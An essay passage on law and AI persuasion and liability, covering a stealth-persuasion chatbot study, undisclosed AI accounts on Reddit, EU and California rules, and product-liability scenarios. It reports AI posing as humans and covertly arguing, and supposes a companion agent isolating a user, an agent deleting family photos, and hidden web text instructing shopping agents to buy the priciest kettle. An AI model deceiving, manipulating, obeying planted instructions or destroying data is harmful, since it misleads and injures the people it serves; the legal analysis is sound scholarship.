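All these participants had agreed to have a conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested a chatbot that had to wait for a relevant moment to argue its case. They built a general-purpose assistant and gave it to 3,160 registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. After four weeks, they secretly instructed some people's assistants to argue against the user's view on universal basic income (regular government payments to everyone) whenever the subject could come up naturally.

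Over eight weeks, the assistant raised the subject in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of these users never encountered it. Support for a $1,500 monthly payment shifted by about one percentage point, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, although a broader measure of attitudes showed a small effect. A single open argument with a chatbot shifted support by 21 points. The users also rated the assistant as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

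This is good evidence that a company could not easily steer its users in secret by changing a chatbot's instructions. It is less reassuring about Reddit, where an account can search for people who are already arguing about the subject instead of waiting for someone to raise it. On r/changemyview, those people have also asked to be persuaded. Chatbot users who dislike what they read can switch to another assistant, but Reddit readers can't avoid an AI they don't know is there.

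### One vote in a hundred

Velez and colleagues expect smaller effects in a prominent election but note that even small ones could decide a close race. If a chatbot with 2 million users in one state quietly favoured a candidate and changed the vote of one user in a hundred, it would change 20,000 votes. Even a tenth of that would exceed the 537 votes by which George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, in 2000.

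No user could show that their vote was one of the 20,000. Even a user who could prove it would have no damages to claim, because nobody may sell a vote and courts have no price for one. A class action would not help, because combining 2 million claims without damages would still produce no damages.

Although the losing candidate's loss is large and obvious, election law is little help. A court can overturn a result because of illegal votes or a false count, but a vote is still legal if the voter was misled.

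### Europe's ban and its threshold

Where people cannot show damage, legislators can regulate the conduct itself. Since 2 February 2025, the EU's AI Act has prohibited AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. The ban applies only if the system appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

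The ban took effect while the Reddit experiment was still running but probably did not cover it. The university could invoke the Act's exemptions for scientific research, though these do not clearly extend to tests on an unsuspecting public. The greater obstacle to applying the ban is the threshold of harm. The European Commission's guidelines cover physical, psychological and financial harm, and changing someone's opinion about teachers' pay is none of these. The Act also mentions harm to groups, so a regulator could argue that swinging an election harms the electorate, but no court has yet tested that argument.

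The second rule has no such threshold. Since 2 August 2026, providers of AI systems that interact directly with people have had to design them so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. Accounts like those on Reddit would plainly fail this requirement. A related duty to label AI-written text on matters of public interest has a wide exception for text that a human has reviewed and somebody takes editorial responsibility for. The Zurich team reviewed every comment, so a similar project could try to rely on this exception.

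The Act also classifies AI meant to influence elections as high-risk, but legislators have postponed the duties for such systems until December 2027. Deceived readers can complain to a national authority, but none of these rules entitles them to compensation. That depends on other laws, including the EU's new product liability rules.

### California's bot law

Since July 2019, a narrower disclosure law in California has prohibited using a bot online to mislead a person in the state about its artificial identity, if the purpose is to deceive them about the content in order to sell something or influence a vote in an election. A clear disclosure is a complete defence. The law does not expressly let the people deceived sue, so enforcement falls mainly to the state.

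The law would not have covered the Reddit accounts, because they were selling nothing and arguing about opinions, not asking for votes. Nor would it have covered the assistant that argued about basic income. Maine's 2025 law on chatbots also covers only trade. A California law in force since January 2026 goes further for companion chatbots. It requires operators to disclose that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person could be misled, and it lets an injured user claim at least $1,000 per violation. A fixed sum like this would solve the problem of measuring the harm on Reddit, if a legislature extended it to bots that pose as people in public debate.

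### The free-speech objection

American legislators draft these laws narrowly because of the First Amendment. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), six of the nine Supreme Court justices found unconstitutional a federal law that made it a crime to falsely claim to hold the Medal of Honor, as Xavier Alvarez had done. The main opinion rejected the idea that a statement loses protection merely because it is false. The government can still punish lies told to get money or other material benefits, but a bot's false claim on Reddit to be a Black man is closer to Alvarez's lie than to fraud. The people who run a bot also have speech rights, even if the bot has none.

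Regulating persuasion itself faces a deeper objection, because political speech is meant to change people's minds, and a government that could punish speech for being too persuasive would be tempted to start with its opponents. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. By that test, much of what the experiments measured is persuasion, since the AI won largely by supplying more facts. A law limiting how many facts an advocate may offer would be absurd. The AI's inaccurate claims are a better target, but fining errors in political argument would silence many humans too.

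A general duty to label bots is more likely to survive in court than a ban on manipulation, though American courts have often been hostile to compelled statements. The Supreme Court protects anonymous speech, and in 1995 it overturned a $100 fine on Margaret McIntyre, an Ohio woman who had handed out unsigned leaflets against a school tax. But a label saying that AI wrote a comment doesn't reveal who is behind it, so someone like McIntyre could use a bot and stay anonymous.

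Labeling a chatbot as AI might not protect people's opinions very much. In the experiment by Velez and colleagues, the people who had the open argument about basic income knew they were talking to a chatbot. They rated it as far more biased and more intent on persuading them than a control group rated its own chatbot, but it still moved their opinions by 21 points.

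## The European Union's new product liability rules

The EU's AI Act bans some manipulative AI systems but gives the people they manipulate no right to compensation. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) gives people a right to compensation when a product harms them, and it counts AI systems as products. The maker of an AI agent can be liable under it without having been careless. However, the directive covers only some kinds of harm, which do not include being overcharged.

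Directive 2024/2853, which each EU member state must write into its own law, replaces a directive from 1985. According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, it applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Older products stay under the 1985 rules, but a substantially modified product counts as new, even if the change comes from a software update or an AI system's continued learning. An agent already on sale will therefore probably come under the new rules once its developer changes it substantially.

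Member states have until the same date to pass laws implementing the directive, as EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853* notes. Germany's cabinet approved a bill in December 2025. Many states miss such deadlines. In January 2023 the European Commission began proceedings against 24 of the 27 for missing the one on collective lawsuits. If a country is late, users there cannot enforce the directive directly against a private company. Its courts would have to interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as possible, and users might be able to claim their losses from the state.

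### What a claimant has to prove

The claimant must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused them damage. Lawyers disagreed about whether software was a product under the 1985 directive. The new directive explicitly covers software, including programs that run in the cloud. It also covers free software if the supplier is acting commercially, for example by collecting personal data in exchange.

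A product is defective if it lacks the safety the public can expect or the law requires. Courts must consider its foreseeable uses and whether it can learn after release. A maker that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. A warning that lists every conceivable danger does not stop an unsafe product from being defective.

The claimant gets help with the evidence in stages:

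- Once a claimant has shown that the claim is plausible, the court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. If the maker refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- The court also presumes a defect if the product broke a safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use.
- If the product was defective and the damage is typical of that defect, the court presumes that one caused the other.
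- If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. Someone suing over an AI system does not have to explain how it works.

The maker can rebut any of these presumptions. The last one matters most in countries such as Germany, where a judge normally has to be convinced that a fact is true, not just that it is more likely than not.

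Makers also have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time. The test is the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, so a developer gains nothing under this defence by not testing its agent. Ramakrishnan worries that developers have an incentive to stay ignorant, and this test removes part of that incentive, although a developer that tests may still have to disclose damaging results. Makers cannot exclude their liability in their terms of service, as software companies routinely try to do.

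### Which harms count

The directive gives a right to compensation only for the types of damage it lists. The lawmakers explained most of their choices in the recitals, the numbered reasons that precede an EU law's binding articles.

| Harm | Covered? | Reason in the recitals |
|---|---|---|
| Death and bodily injury | Yes | Protecting people's health |
| Damage to psychological health | Only if medically recognised | Legal certainty |
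| Damage to property | Yes, except the defective product itself and property used only for work | The law protects people, not businesses |
| Destroyed or corrupted data | Yes, unless used for work, even partly | Digital assets have become more valuable, but covering work data might cause too many lawsuits |
| Pure economic loss, privacy infringements, discrimination | Not by themselves | None, except that other laws may still provide compensation |

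Lost money does count when it follows from a harm on the list, as when an injured person cannot work.

The best explanation for leaving out pure economic loss is that the rules define a defect by how safe a product is, not how well it does its job. An agent that buys an overpriced kettle, for example, works badly but isn't dangerous. This explanation is much less convincing for leaving out discrimination, which can do a person serious and lasting harm.

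The old rules also excluded property damage worth less than €500. The new directive has no minimum, so the maker of an agent that ruins a €40 kettle by running it dry could be liable, and a consumer group could combine many such claims.

### A user with depression

Suppose a man talks to a companion agent every night for a year. It discourages him from seeing his friends, and a doctor diagnoses him with depression. He spends €3,000 on therapy and loses €5,000 in wages.

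His harm is on the list because a doctor has certified a recognised illness that needs treatment. He could recover the €8,000, plus compensation for his suffering if national law allows it. A user who was only lonelier or more irritable would get nothing.

He would then have to show that the agent was defective, meaning less safe than the public can expect. He would not have to prove that the developer had been careless, as K.G.M. had to prove of Meta and YouTube. He could ask the court to order the developer to disclose any records showing that the agent often discouraged users from seeing friends. Causation would still be difficult to prove, as it was for K.G.M., but he could ask the court to presume it if the agent was a likely cause.

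The developer's best argument would be that the agent only gave him information, which the directive does not treat as a product. In 2021 the EU's highest court ruled against an Austrian woman who had a toxic reaction after following a newspaper's health column. The column said to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. The court held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. But an agent generates its replies by running software, and the directive covers damage that software causes when it runs. The man could also argue that the defect was in the agent's behavior over a year, not in a single wrong sentence. That argument seems stronger, but no court has ruled on it under the new directive.

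### A user whose files were deleted

The new rules also cover lost personal data, as when a woman asks an agent to tidy her laptop and it deletes ten years of family photographs. A court could treat the deletion as an obvious malfunction and presume a defect, unless her instructions were so careless that she was partly to blame. If a stranger had hacked the agent through a security flaw, the developer would still owe her the full amount.

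She could claim what it cost to get the photographs back, such as €600 if a recovery firm charged that much. If she had a free backup, she would have lost nothing that the directive compensates. If the photographs were permanently lost, their market value would be close to zero, and compensation for their sentimental value would depend on her country's law.

The directive would not compensate her for a spreadsheet that she used for both her household budget and her freelance work. But if the agent had destroyed her laptop by overheating it, her occasional work on it would not rule out compensation, because the directive excludes property only if it is used exclusively for work.

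### A user overcharged by a few euros

If a shopping agent steers a user to a kettle that costs €6 more than it should, the user has no claim under the directive, whatever the evidence, because the loss is purely economic. National lawmakers cannot add this kind of loss to their product liability rules, since the directive does not let them be more generous than it is, but they can provide compensation for it under other laws.

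One such law, already in force, is the EU's rules on unfair commercial practices, which ban traders from showing search results without disclosing that sellers paid for a higher ranking. Since 2022 member states have also had to let consumers harmed by unfair practices claim compensation or a price reduction. If the agent ranked kettles by undisclosed commission, the user would have a reasonable claim for €6. If the agent only bargained badly, the user would probably have no claim, as under US consumer protection law.

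### The AI Liability Directive

In September 2022, the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive on the same day as the new product rules, to cover claims that depend on fault. The directive would have made these claims easier to prove when AI was involved. It would not have created a new right to compensation, and each country would still have decided which harms qualify.

Its first change concerned evidence about high-risk AI systems, a category in the AI Act that includes software for screening job applicants. Suppose a woman suspected that such software had rejected her because of her sex. If the developer refused to show her its records, a court could have ordered it to disclose them. If the developer still refused, the court would have presumed that it had broken its duty of care.

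The second change was a presumption that the developer's breach of duty had influenced the software's output. It would have applied if the duty was meant to prevent this kind of harm and the breach had probably influenced the output. The claimant would still have had to prove that the output harmed her. For AI systems that were not high-risk, the presumption would have applied only if the court also thought causation excessively difficult to prove.

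Industry groups and some members of the European Parliament thought the proposed AI Liability Directive premature, because neither the AI Act nor the new product rules had fully taken effect. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal, saying it foresaw no agreement, and it did so that October. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, later argued that member countries would have implemented the directive differently. Her argument supports proposing a regulation instead, since a regulation applies directly in every member country. A study for the Parliament had recommended one.

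Axel Voss, the German member who led the Parliament's work on the proposal, said that only big technology companies would benefit from the withdrawal. Consumer and digital rights groups asked for new rules to replace it. Their case is strong for the rejected job applicant, because the product directive does not cover discrimination and she has little chance of examining the software. It is weaker for the overcharged shopper, because making causation easier to prove would not have made a lawsuit over €6 worthwhile.

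### Suing together in Europe

Small claims need to be combined, and since June 2023 the Representative Actions Directive of 2020 has required every member state to have a procedure for doing so. It covers breaches of many EU consumer laws, including those on defective products and unfair commercial practices. The product liability directive also expressly allows someone to claim on behalf of several injured people.

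Any affected customer can bring a US class action on behalf of everyone, but under the EU's Representative Actions Directive only an approved body can sue, usually a non-profit consumer organisation. It can ask a court to stop an unlawful practice without proving that anybody lost money or that the firm was negligent. It can also seek compensation, but the loser normally pays the winner's legal costs and the directive discourages punitive damages.

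Each country decides whether consumers are included in a collective lawsuit automatically or have to sign up, but people living abroad must always sign up. Germany requires everyone to register. The Netherlands includes its own residents unless they opt out, as in American class actions.

If the shopping agent had 10 million users spread evenly across the EU's population, about 1.9 million would be German, and together they would have lost about €11 million. If 7% of them registered for the claim, the share that received payments in the Facebook settlement, it would be worth about €780,000. German law bars outside investors from taking more than 10% of the proceeds, so an investor could earn at most €78,000, and expert evidence alone might cost more than that. In the Netherlands, a consumer group could sue for all of the roughly 400,000 Dutch users, whose losses would total €2.4 million.

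The biggest European payments have gone to people with large individual losses. In 2020, under an earlier German law, Volkswagen offered about €830 million to some 260,000 owners of diesel cars rigged to pass emissions tests, or between €1,350 and €6,257 each. In 2024 it agreed to pay more than €50 million to about 60,000 Italian owners. France allowed consumer class actions from 2014, but by 2020 claimants had brought only 21 group actions of any kind, and no court had held a company liable in one.

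Collective actions have since become more common across the EU, according to *Digital Fairness Act*, a briefing by the law firm A&L Goodbody. The new German procedure has also attracted some small claims. In 2023 the country's federation of consumer organisations sued Vodafone for raising the price of existing internet contracts by €5 a month, and tens of thousands of customers registered. However, that loss of €60 a year is ten times the kettle overcharge, and every customer could see it on the bill.

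### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), proposed on 11 November, would replace the rules on unfair commercial practices with a regulation. It would keep the substance of the old rules and add new ones on manipulative design, addictive features and personalised prices. The Parliament and the member states' governments have not yet taken positions on it, and it would not apply until 12 months after entering into force.

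Article 10 would ban any trader from running an online interface that is likely to deceive or manipulate consumers. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) points out that a similar ban in the EU's Digital Services Act covers only online platforms and leaves out practices that consumer law already regulates. Ten listed practices would always be unlawful, including fake notifications, repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision and deliberately complicated ways of refusing. The Commission could add to the list without a new law, so it could respond faster to new practices.

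Large cross-border violations could lead to fines of up to 6% of a company's worldwide turnover. Breaking the new rules would automatically count as an unfair practice, so consumers could claim compensation under the same remedies as before. The Commission estimates that the proposal would prevent €13.7 billion of harm to consumers a year, including wasted time, or about €30 for each person in the EU.

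Domínguez de Olazábal, who advises the campaign group European Digital Rights, writes in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (2026) that the proposed Digital Fairness Act also has rules on AI agents that act for consumers. She leaves those rules for separate analysis, as do Sibony, Esposito and colleagues in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (2026). Sibony and colleagues consider it an open question whether the proposal protects consumers well enough where agents are involved.

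Before the proposal came out, the CERRE think tank paper *Agentic AI and consumer protection* identified two gaps for it to fill. Existing EU rules give little guidance on whether the consumer, the agent's supplier or the shop should bear the loss when an agent buys the wrong thing. They also protect people from manipulative design but do not protect the agents that shop for them.

The design ban alone might not close the second gap. Suppose a shop hides text on its website that instructs any visiting agent to choose its most expensive kettle. The text deceives software, and no consumer reads it. But the ban also covers interfaces that otherwise "materially distort the economic behaviour of consumers", so a consumer group could argue that a purchase by someone's agent is that person's economic behaviour. That seems the better reading, because the consumer pays for the kettle whether the text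 deceives them or their agent.

The rule on personalised prices would stop a trader from using a customer's profile to set a price in a way likely to cause harm, but only if the trader knows "with reasonable certainty" that the customer is a child or vulnerable. An agent's supplier could still use what it knew about an ordinary adult's budget to charge more.

Article 17 covers features that encourage compulsive use, such as autoplay, endless scrolling and some interactions with AI. Companies would mostly have to let users turn these features off. The Commission considered requiring companies to turn them off by default but decided against it, partly because this would disrupt their business models. Domínguez de Olazábal objects that this leaves people to protect themselves from features that companies test and profit from. Meta's projection that hardly any teenagers would use Instagram's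 optional time limit supports her objection.
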